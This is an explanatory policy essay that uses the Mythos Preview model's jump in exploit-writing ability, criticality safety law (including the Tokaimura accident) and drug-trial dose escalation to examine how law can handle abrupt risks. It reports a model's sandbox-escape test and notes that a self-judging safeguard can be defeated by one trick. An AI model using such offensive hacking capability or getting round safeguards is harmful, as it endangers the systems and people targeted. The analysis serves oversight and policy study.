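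The method places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b. In a common version, the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a determines how steeply scores rise with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a = 1, the expected score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a model two units above it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every benchmark. A model that took only hard benchmarks can be compared with one that took only easy benchmarks through the models that took both. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

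Anthropic then plotted the ability of its best models against time and fitted two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean steady progress and a ratio of 2 would mean that ability had begun to rise twice as fast. Anthropic got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it chose as the breakpoint.

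The breakpoint matters this much because there are so few models on the line that one unusual model can change the result. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores three points higher than the one before, until the last scores nine points higher. If the later period begins at the second-to-last model, it covers nine points in three months, three times the old pace. If it begins two models earlier, it covers 15 points in nine months, about 1.7 times the old pace.

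The estimate for Mythos Preview also has wide error bars. When Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, the result varied considerably. Anthropic says this is because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model and few are at its level.

The formula shows why easy benchmarks are uninformative. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model five units above it 99.3%. On a benchmark with 35 tasks, that difference is less than half a task. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a collection of hacking problems, in each of ten attempts. This result puts a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit, since any sufficiently able model would get the same score. An authority that relied on such a benchmark, which researchers call saturated, would see scores level off near the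 maximum and could not tell whether the next model was slightly or much better.

The slope ratio is also a measure of general ability, so measuring the jump in hacking ability requires hacking tests. Anthropic introduced the ratio to look for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that the recent gains came from advances that human researchers made and that the company keeps secret.

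### What outsiders measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. No earlier model had completed it, but Mythos Preview did in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

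AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The share of completed attacks went from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps rose by a little over a third. Anyone following the step counts would have known that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

AISI had also estimated how fast models were improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded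 both trends. It is unclear by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, is the most thorough independent analysis. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index like Anthropic's. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, which means writing an exploit for a known flaw. Epoch AI then compared each model's score with the straight line that scores had followed since early 2025.

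| Model | Months ahead of the trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 | 1 to 5 |

The intervals overlap, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is three months ahead of schedule. This gap was hard to see at first. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing. According to Epoch AI, the models had looked so similar because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The difference became clear after researchers published harder benchmarks. For several weeks, an official who compared the two models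 on the available tests could have reached the wrong conclusion, even though nobody had made a mistake in the testing.

### Was it really a jump?

The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit development. Anthropic's testers had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes depended on the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview also did better than the older models when the testers removed those two flaws.

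It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise looks like an effect of the new model, but spending surged at the same time, partly because Anthropic was giving away free use. Many of these organisations might have found many of the flaws with an older model if they had searched as hard. Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). AISLE, a security firm, claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it.

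The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Security researchers had already searched curl with several AI tools, and a scan with Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, reported the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

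Mythos Preview evidently missed many vulnerabilities in curl, so a lack of remaining flaws does not explain the scan's results. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that other people found 18 more after the scan, one of them 25 years old. In the autumn Stenberg announced fixes for another 22, including one of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. The later searchers had several more months, however, so the comparison does not prove that their tools were better.

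Some commentators suspected a sales tactic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a model that soon seemed harmless, and describes "elements of a publicity stunt". A company benefits when people believe that its product is dangerously good. But AISI and Epoch AI found a real advance in carrying out attacks, which had concerned Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release, and the doubts about finding flaws do not affect that reason.

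It is still unclear how well the model would do against a well-defended target. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In one of the harder tests Anthropic describes, the model failed to find any new way out of a sealed environment that was up to date and properly configured.

### What a regulator could have known, and when

No law required Anthropic to tell an authority about the model's hacking ability as soon as the company discovered it. Based on the published facts, a regulator relying on one of three triggers (the compute used in training, the model's release, or a capability evaluation) would have learned roughly the following.

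| Trigger | By 24 February | By 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anthropic is training a large model | The same |
| Release | Nothing | Nothing, or that some 50 organisations have access, if the law counts limited access |
| Capability | Whatever a compulsory hacking test would have found in an early version | The model writes working exploits where its predecessor almost always failed |

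A notification based on compute would have come first, perhaps months before February. But officials would have received similar notices about other frontier models, and nothing in this one would have indicated hacking ability. The compute figure might even have reassured officials, because Anthropic credits research advances for its recent gains, and raw compute does not include the effect of better methods.

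Outsiders cannot check how large that effect was, because Anthropic has published no compute figure for Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of its successor as undisclosed too. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public sources whether hacking ability rose sharply with scale, which would make this an abrupt risk in the strict sense. The rise was certainly fast, and larger than forecasters had expected. A compute trigger would at least have given an authority the figure it needed to investigate further.

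A duty triggered by release would have applied too late. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks from 24 February before the public knew it existed. If "release" meant general sale, the duty would not have applied until Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began. If legislators had also counted limited access for outside partners, the duty would have applied some weeks before the April announcement. Even then, an authority would have learned nothing about the period when the model was available only inside the company. During that period, someone might have stolen the model, or it might have damaged Anthropic's own systems.

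The public record during those six weeks was misleading. In March Carlini and colleagues had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic already had a model for which it was false. A regulator who read everything the company published would have concluded that its models were still mostly unable to produce working exploits.

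A capability trigger could have revealed the danger earliest if the law had required a hacking test before internal use. The testers' remark about knowing "within hours" suggests that such a test need not have taken long. The choice of test would have been crucial, because a perfect score on Cybench would not have shown how much further the model could go. The Firefox experiment would have shown the difference between the models at once, because the older one had done so badly at it. A benchmark named in a statute will probably be saturated by the time it matters, so it would be safer to let an agency replace the test as models improve.

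One test would not have been enough either, because an authority that tested only the February version would have underestimated the model that existed six weeks later. The version that Epoch AI calls early was much weaker than the one partners received in April. The newer version AISI later obtained completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version it first examined. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. AISI points out that such gains do not always require a new model.

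Governments learned about Mythos Preview before the public did because Anthropic chose to tell them. It gave early access to outside testers, including government organisations, and discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials. How much time this gave officials depends on when they were told. AISI's report that GPT-5.5 could complete the same simulated attack came a little over nine weeks after 24 February and just over three weeks after the announcement of 7 April.

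## Fissile material: a threshold that physics supplies

A small amount of uranium or plutonium does nothing noticeable, but a larger amount gives off deadly radiation. Physicists can calculate where the change happens, so engineers who handle these materials can look up the figure. Nobody could have looked up the amount of compute at which a model would begin to write working exploits. If law can deal with any abrupt risk, it should be able to deal with the one from fissile material.

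### How a critical mass works

Uranium-235 is fissile, which means that its atoms can split when a neutron, a particle from another atom's core, hits them. Each split releases energy, radiation and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the material, some disappear into atoms that do not split, and some split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If a lump of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons, small differences in k have these effects:

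| Generations later | Neutrons if k = 0.9 | Neutrons if k = 1 | Neutrons if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 117,391 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | about 13.8 million |

A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k is exactly 1.

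Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons appear late, often by several seconds. Reactor operators keep k so close to 1 that the reaction depends on these late neutrons, which gives them time to control it. In an accident, k can rise past this range, and the reaction multiplies within a fraction of a second. In a tank of liquid, the burst heats the liquid and fills it with gas bubbles, which lowers k again. The tank therefore does not explode like a bomb, but it may keep giving off radiation for hours.

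Adding material raises k because neutrons arise throughout the volume but escape only through the surface, just as heat does in the merchant's heap of powder. Shape matters for the same reason. Forty litres of uranium solution in a tank 45 centimetres wide stand about 25 centimetres high. The same solution in a column 15 centimetres wide would stand more than two metres high and have about 60% more surface, so more neutrons would escape.

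Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A bare ball of nearly pure uranium-235 metal goes critical at roughly 50 kilograms, but about 800 grams can be enough in water. Water around a container also reflects escaping neutrons back in. The critical mass also depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. At 1% enrichment, uranium mixed evenly with water cannot go critical in any quantity, but rods of the same uranium standing in water can at about two tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material* also lists density, temperature and chemical form as factors. A critical mass therefore applies to one set of conditions, and an engineer has to know them all to calculate it.

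Physicists can also measure how close they are to the threshold before they reach it. If a steady source feeds neutrons into material with k below 1, each source neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is 2 neutrons at a k of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Experimenters add fuel a little at a time and use the rising neutron count to work out how much more they can add. *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, a plan for starting up a university reactor, predicts a critical mass of 715 grams, plus or minus 50.

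### Limits, alarms and double contingency

A US company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold more than small amounts of fissile material. If the licence allows more than a certain number of grams, *Criticality accident requirements* (10 CFR 70.24), a section of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, also requires the company to have radiation alarms. Another section, *Critical mass*, lists smaller amounts that the law treats as too little to form a critical mass.

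| Material | Alarms required above | Too little for a critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 700 g | up to 350 g |
| Uranium-235, if no uranium is enriched above 4% | 1,500 g | up to 350 g |
| Uranium-233 | 520 g | up to 200 g |
| Plutonium | 450 g | up to 200 g |

The limit of 700 grams is just below the roughly 800 grams of uranium-235 that can go critical in water. It allows for the most dangerous shape and amount of water, so an official only has to know the weight. The alarm limits are halved if large amounts of graphite, heavy water or beryllium may be present, because these can lower the critical mass further. A company that keeps two kilograms in safe columns still has to buy alarms, but they cost little compared with an accident. The duty depends on the amount the licence allows rather than the amount in stock, so it applies before the material arrives.

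The limit of 350 grams of uranium-235 leaves a wider margin. Someone who mistakenly puts in twice the permitted amount will have 700 grams, which is still below the critical mass. For mixtures, the fractions of each material's limit must not add up to more than one. A company with 175 grams of uranium-235 has used half its allowance and can add up to 100 grams of plutonium.

The alarms must detect a burst that would give a person two metres away 20 rads within a minute, and the company must hold evacuation drills so that everyone leaves when an alarm sounds. But alarms do not prevent accidents, and people standing next to the tank may receive a fatal dose before they can run. Operators of nuclear power plants can choose prevention instead. The NRC's *Criticality accident requirements* for reactors lets them do without these alarms if they meet other conditions, such as never storing more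 fuel together than would be safe in the most dangerous amount of water. Engineers calculate k for such stores, and a common ceiling is 0.95.

For other plants, the main rule of prevention is the double contingency principle, under which designers should ensure that an accident would take "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The wording comes from an American engineering standard, as quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Definitions and Acronyms*. The NRC requires new plants to follow the principle, and separately requires that accidents with severe consequences be highly unlikely.

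Suppose workers exceed the weight limit once in 1,000 batches and use a vessel of the wrong shape once in 1,000 batches. If the two mistakes are independent, they coincide once in a million batches. If the same badly trained person makes both decisions, they may coincide nearly once in 1,000 batches. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* also reports that inspectors found uranium enrichment plants had counted events as unlikely without any controls to make them so. The legal standard has also been unclear. *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, by the NRC engineer Tripp, lists as an open problem whether a plant that meets the double contingency principle has made an accident "highly unlikely".

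The record suggests that the controls work fairly well. Of the 22 known criticality accidents at processing plants in Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan up to 1999, 17 happened before 1969. The American and British accidents happened because people misused equipment or because procedures were inadequate or not followed, never because of a mistake about the critical mass.

### Tokaimura, 1999

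JCO, a Japanese company, had a small building in Tokaimura where it occasionally prepared uranium for an experimental reactor. This uranium was enriched to 18.8%, while the uranium in JCO's main business was enriched to at most 5%. At the higher enrichment, its licence limited JCO to 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999). That amount contains about 450 grams of uranium-235, too little to go critical in water whatever the shape of the tank.

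Under the approved procedure, workers dissolved uranium powder in acid in one tank and mixed the solution in a narrow column, whose shape kept k low, before transferring it to a wide precipitation tank. In November 1996, JCO began letting workers dissolve the powder in steel buckets without asking the regulator. The NRC (2000), in a review of the accident, reports that JCO's safety division had not approved the change. Company spokesmen told the media that JCO had not submitted the change to the regulator because the company knew it would be refused.

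In September 1999 the workers violated even the company's own procedure by skipping the column and pouring the solution straight into the wide tank, where they could mix it with a mechanical stirrer. They added four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. The tank then held about six times the limit, but nothing happened. The chain reaction began at 10:35, as they poured in the seventh batch. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from Japan's official inquiry, puts the total at about 16.6 kilograms, almost seven times the permitted batch.

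The three workers received very different doses, given below in gray equivalent, a unit of absorbed radiation that accounts for the greater harm neutrons do. Without treatment, 4 to 5 gray kills about half the people exposed.

| Worker | IAEA's first estimate | Inquiry's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the tank | 10–20 | 16–20 | Died on 21 December 1999 |
| B, at the tank | 6–10 | 6–10 | Died in April 2000 |
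| C, in the next room | 1.2–5.5 | 1–4.5 | Survived |

The NRC's staff left the second death out of their review because it came so late, and NRC commissioners asked them to add it.

The reaction went on for about 20 hours, partly because a jacket of cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into it. JCO had gamma-ray alarms, which sounded at once, but no neutron monitors, and nobody measured neutrons until after 17:00. By then the mayor had begun to evacuate people living within 350 metres. Workers stopped the reaction by draining the jacket in shifts of two or three minutes. Others then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors.

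The inquiry found that the workers' breach of the limit directly caused the accident, but it also blamed the company and the regulator. Officials had reviewed the design of the equipment but paid too little attention to how people would use it. According to the NRC, the officials' licence review had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence" through malfunction or other failures, so they required no criticality alarm. They had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby in 1997, they decided that JCO needed no inspection because it had reported no incidents. JCO had since laid off about a third of its staff, and two of the three workers had never run this process.

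When a risk appears abruptly, a clean record is poor evidence of safety. The first six batches were uneventful. A neutron counter beside the tank, used with a small neutron source, might have shown that the threshold was near, but nobody was looking for it. The inquiry's chairman wrote that the nuclear industry, unlike many others, could not learn its limits by trial and error. Two men died because the law relied on a procedure that no official checked, even though the physics had been known for half a century.

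The double contingency principle had failed as well. The weight limit and the narrow column should have been separate safeguards, but pouring every batch into the wide tank defeated both. After the accident, Japan required regular inspections of such plants. The NRC, judging its own work, concluded that its alarm rules, inspections and training requirements made a similar accident unlikely in the United States and that it did not need to make changes.

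### How far the comparison with AI holds

The law of fissile material starts from a known, fixed threshold. The amount of uranium-235 that goes critical in water is the same today as in 1950. The threshold for AI is unknown, and better training methods keep lowering it. AI's abilities to hack and to help with biological weapons may also become dangerous at quite different scales, so one threshold might not cover both.

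AI law can also have a measurable trigger, since a developer can state its planned training compute in advance, just as a company can state how many grams of fissile material it wants to hold. But compute is much weaker evidence of danger or safety than mass is. Someone with less than 700 grams of uranium-235 in ordinary water cannot cause a chain reaction, however careless they are, while no amount of compute used for today's models gives a similar assurance.

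The greatest difference is that nobody can calculate a safety margin for AI. A legislature can set a limit at half the critical mass of a fissile material, but it cannot do the same for compute because nobody knows the amount at which the risk appears. Forecasts from smaller models sometimes work but often fail, and they are far less precise than the university reactor's figure of 715 grams.

Researchers disagree about whether the physics is a good comparison. Hong and Hong call the sudden change in their small Shakespeare model a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as water freezing. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on scoring suggest the opposite for some abilities, because a model that improves smoothly has no critical point. However, k also rises smoothly as someone adds uranium, and the outcome still changes abruptly when k reaches 1. A smoothly improving model could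 likewise become dangerous suddenly, for instance when it can complete the last step of an attack. Engineers working with uranium know which quantity to watch and at what value the danger begins. The step counts in AISI's simulated attack are perhaps the nearest equivalent for hacking, but nobody knows what count would mean serious harm outside the test.

Double contingency could be more useful for AI than gram limits, since two safeguards can help even where the threshold is unknown. A developer might offer a model only to vetted customers and also block dangerous requests, so a criminal would have to get past both. Here too, the safeguards would have to be independent. If a developer uses the same model to answer requests and to judge whether they are harmful, the same trick may defeat both safeguards.

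## Drugs: raising the dose in steps, and licensing early or late

Unlike the critical mass of a nuclear material, the dose at which a new drug becomes dangerous to people isn't known before the first human trial. Results from animals and from cells in dishes may not hold for people. Researchers therefore begin with a small dose, watch the volunteers and raise the dose in steps. This is the established legal practice closest to training a model, testing it and then training a larger one. The method failed in London in 2006, when the first dose was already too high, and in Rennes in 2016, when a deadly dose followed a series of apparently harmless ones.

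### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by attaching to CD28, a protein on their surface. Its developers wanted to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the volunteers, describes the first trial in people. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and two received a placebo. Within 95 minutes all six had back pain, and most had severe headaches. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, and their lungs and kidneys were failing. All survived, two of them after 8 and 16 days of intensive organ support.

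Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks, according to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug. The developers converted this to an equivalent of 16 mg/kg in people, according to a presentation by Sims. A safety factor of ten would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but they divided by 160. The volunteers therefore received 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

Sims also calculates a starting dose from the other end, by estimating the smallest dose that should have any effect. About 0.001 mg/kg would occupy 10% of a person's CD28 receptors, and the volunteers received a hundred times as much. In the simplest model of binding, a dose d occupies a share d / (d + K) of the receptors, where K is the dose that occupies half of them. If 0.001 mg/kg occupies 10%, K is 0.009 mg/kg, and other doses have these effects:

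| Dose (mg/kg) | Share of receptors occupied |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 53% |
| 0.1 (the dose given) | 92% |
| 1.6 (with a safety factor of ten) | 99% |

By this calculation, the first dose was nearly enough to produce the drug's full effect. A British expert group later calculated a receptor occupancy of 86 to 91%, and *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports 45 to 80% from laboratory measurements. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high for a first dose of a drug that works in a new way.

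The monkeys had shown no sign of the danger. Researchers later attributed this to differences between monkeys and people in where CD28 occurs, though *Living in LALA land* adds that they probably underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. A safety factor of 160 protects people only if the animals respond to the drug in roughly the same way. Otherwise, a dose set by dividing theirs by 160 looks cautious but has little to do with the danger to people.

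The accident harmed six men instead of one because the infusions were too close together. Suntharalingam and colleagues report that the infusions were ten minutes apart and that the first headaches came after 50 to 90 minutes. The last of the eight men began his infusion 70 minutes after the first, so nearly everyone had received his dose before anyone could have noticed a problem. Waiting two hours after the first man to receive the drug would have spared the other five. Regulators found no contamination and no mistake in the manufacture or administration of the drug.

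The expert group, led by Gordon Duff, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group wanted researchers in trials of this kind to give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction. A European guideline followed in 2007.

### Rennes, 2016

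BIA 10-2474, made by the Portuguese company Bial, blocks an enzyme called FAAH, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. Other companies had tested about ten drugs of this type. Some had been disappointing, but none had caused this kind of harm. An expert committee appointed by France's medicines agency, ANSM, reconstructed the trial in the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016).

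Volunteers first took single doses, rising from 0.25 to 100 mg. Other groups then took a daily dose for ten days, starting at 2.5 mg and doubling with each group up to 20 mg. By then 84 people had taken the drug without a severe reaction, according to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*. The next group took 50 mg a day.

| Group | Daily dose | Days | Total dose | Outcome |
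|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single dose | 100 mg | 1 | 100 mg | No serious harm |
| Fourth repeated dose | 20 mg | 10 | 200 mg | No serious harm |
| Fifth repeated dose | 50 mg | 5 or 6 | 250–300 mg | Five of six ill, one of whom died |

On the evening of the fifth day, 10 January 2016, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. Biotrial, the company that ran the trial, gave the other five their sixth dose at eight the next morning, without waiting for the volunteer's brain scan results. Four of them developed symptoms such as headaches, loss of coordination and impaired memory. The first volunteer died, and two others still had symptoms when they left the hospital.

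ANSM's committee writes that the harm appeared at a certain dose "as if something gave way or swung suddenly." The committee thinks the drug most likely attached to other parts of brain cells once it had blocked all the available FAAH, its intended target. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that US and European regulators also concluded that the harm came from such unintended targets and was specific to this drug.

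The drug probably also built up from day to day, because the body clears large doses more slowly. If the body normally clears half of a drug in ten hours, someone taking 50 mg a day has about 62 mg in the body just after the fifth dose. If the doses overload the clearance process and it takes 48 hours to clear half, the amount is about 141 mg, more than twice what experience with small doses would predict.

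A group of six is also too small to rule out a large risk. If a dose seriously harms one person in five, there is a 26% chance that none of the six volunteers will be seriously harmed. Even if none are, the risk to each person could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Still, there were warning signs. Researchers had expected from the animal data that it would take 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely, but 5 mg was almost enough in the volunteers. Nobody revised the plan, although 50 mg was ten times that dose. Two volunteers on 10 mg twice had blurred vision for ten to thirty minutes, which the investigators did not consider relevant. The 20 mg group's blood samples contained the first hints that the drug was building up, but when the researchers set the next dose, they had such data only up to the 10 mg group. They then multiplied the dose by 2.5 instead of 2, the largest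 step in the repeated-dose series.

Sources disagree about how much the animal tests had revealed. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of these drugs, lists deaths among the test animals, and weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses. The French committee found nothing that should have ruled out a human trial. It warned that after an accident, people will almost always find something in high-dose animal data that seems to fit. But it also thought that the drug looked less safe in animals than its predecessors, whose data a regulator could have compared with the new drug's if companies had been required to share them.

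The trial had complied with the rules in force. The committee blamed a "supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic", which suggests that a schedule of steps may not be enough.

### The rules for raising a dose

At *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, an official of the British medicines regulator explained that the Rennes trial had prompted a revision of the 2007 guideline. The result is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect in February 2018. Its recommendations differ from what researchers did in the two trials:

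| Matter | What the researchers did | What the guideline recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose | London: a tolerated animal dose, adjusted and divided by 160 | Below the dose expected to be active in people, unless there is a strong scientific reason |
| First volunteers | London: ten minutes apart. Rennes: whole repeated-dose groups at once | Normally one person on the drug first in every group, then a pause |
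| Evidence for the next step | Rennes: blood data from two groups earlier | A review of the group immediately before |
| Highest dose | Rennes: a plan for up to 20 times the dose that blocked the target | Generally within the range where the drug has its intended effect |
| When to stop | Rennes: severe intolerance in four of eight volunteers | One serious reaction, or two severe ones in the same group |

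Under the guideline, researchers should also take smaller steps if the drug is leaving the body more slowly than expected, or if the dose-response curve is steep, meaning that a small increase in dose makes a large difference. A company that wants to exceed the maximum in its approved plan needs a formal amendment.

Treating one volunteer first would have limited the London accident to one person. In Rennes it would have helped only if the researchers had watched that person for at least five days, since nothing happened before then. A stricter stopping rule would have spared five people their sixth dose, but they had already taken five doses. The limit on the highest dose would probably have prevented the Rennes accident, because tests of the volunteers' blood had shown that doses above 5 or 10 mg would gain nothing. AI has no obvious equivalent to this limit, because customers nearly always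 have a use for a more capable model.

Developers of drugs that activate the immune system now commonly base the starting dose on the smallest expected effect. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* cites a count in which developers of 14 out of 17 such antibodies had used this method. But developers still have to choose which effect to measure. Occupying 10% of each of ERY974's two targets would take concentrations 300 and 40,000 times higher than the one at which the drug began to kill cancer cells in a dish. Measuring occupancy would have exposed the danger of TGN1412, but relying on it for ERY974 could have led to a dangerous starting dose.

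Starting at a low dose slows a trial. Going from 0.001 to 0.1 mg/kg by doubling takes seven steps, each with its own group and review. Proposals to check AI models at fixed multiples of compute involve the same choice between large steps and slow progress.

### Permission to sell

The first trials of a drug involve a few dozen people and later ones perhaps a few thousand, but once it is on sale, millions may take it. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 patients, there is a 74% chance of no deaths from the drug, while among a million customers about 100 will die. The harm appears suddenly when the number of users jumps, even though the risk to each patient stays the same.

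The best-known case is thalidomide, which the German company Grünenthal began to sell as a sedative in 1957. Adults seemed to tolerate even very large doses, but if a woman took it between about the 20th and the 36th day after conception, it could severely damage the embryo's limbs and organs. About 10,000 children were born with such injuries before doctors traced them to the drug and Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

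Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. The law of 1938 required notification and a waiting period: a company submitted safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could begin sales if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, considered the data inadequate and kept demanding more, which restarted the 60 days each time. But the law hardly regulated trials, and the American firm had already handed out more than 2.5 million tablets through over 1,000 doctors as a supposed trial. The FDA knew of 17 affected births in the country.

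In October 1962 Congress replaced the notification with a licence. Since then a company has needed FDA approval to sell a new drug, and to get it must supply proof that the drug is safe and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. If an official is slow or uncertain, the drug now stays off the market, whereas under the old law it would have gone on sale. Congress also strengthened control over trials. A company now has to submit its plans before it gives a new drug to people and then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial.

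Delay harms patients as well. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs a year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before the law and that fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too. Few people doubt that the law caused some of the decline, but how much remains uncertain.

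Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimate that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. Thus an approval system can become faster without becoming much more dangerous if somebody pays for enough staff. This doesn't settle how strict the system should be, since the standard of evidence stayed the same.

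### Approval first, proof later

Many AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's offices in the 1980s because they could not wait years for trials to finish. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. For a serious disease, a company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the company might show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours before it knows whether patients live longer. The company can then sell the drug but has to finish a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

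A surrogate can mislead badly. Doctors used to give heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. Two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as intended, but when researchers compared them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Benchmarks for AI models are surrogates too, and few have been checked comparably against real-world outcomes.

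In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials*, that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials and that 35 of these were past their planned completion dates, one by almost 12 years. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry, and patients have little reason to join a trial in which they may get a placebo.

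Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approvals, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Only 20 of the 46 had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better. At least nine drugs therefore gained regular approval without such evidence, usually based on another surrogate measure.

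Withdrawing a drug's approval is slow if the maker resists. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020 but did not do so until April 2023, after a hearing.

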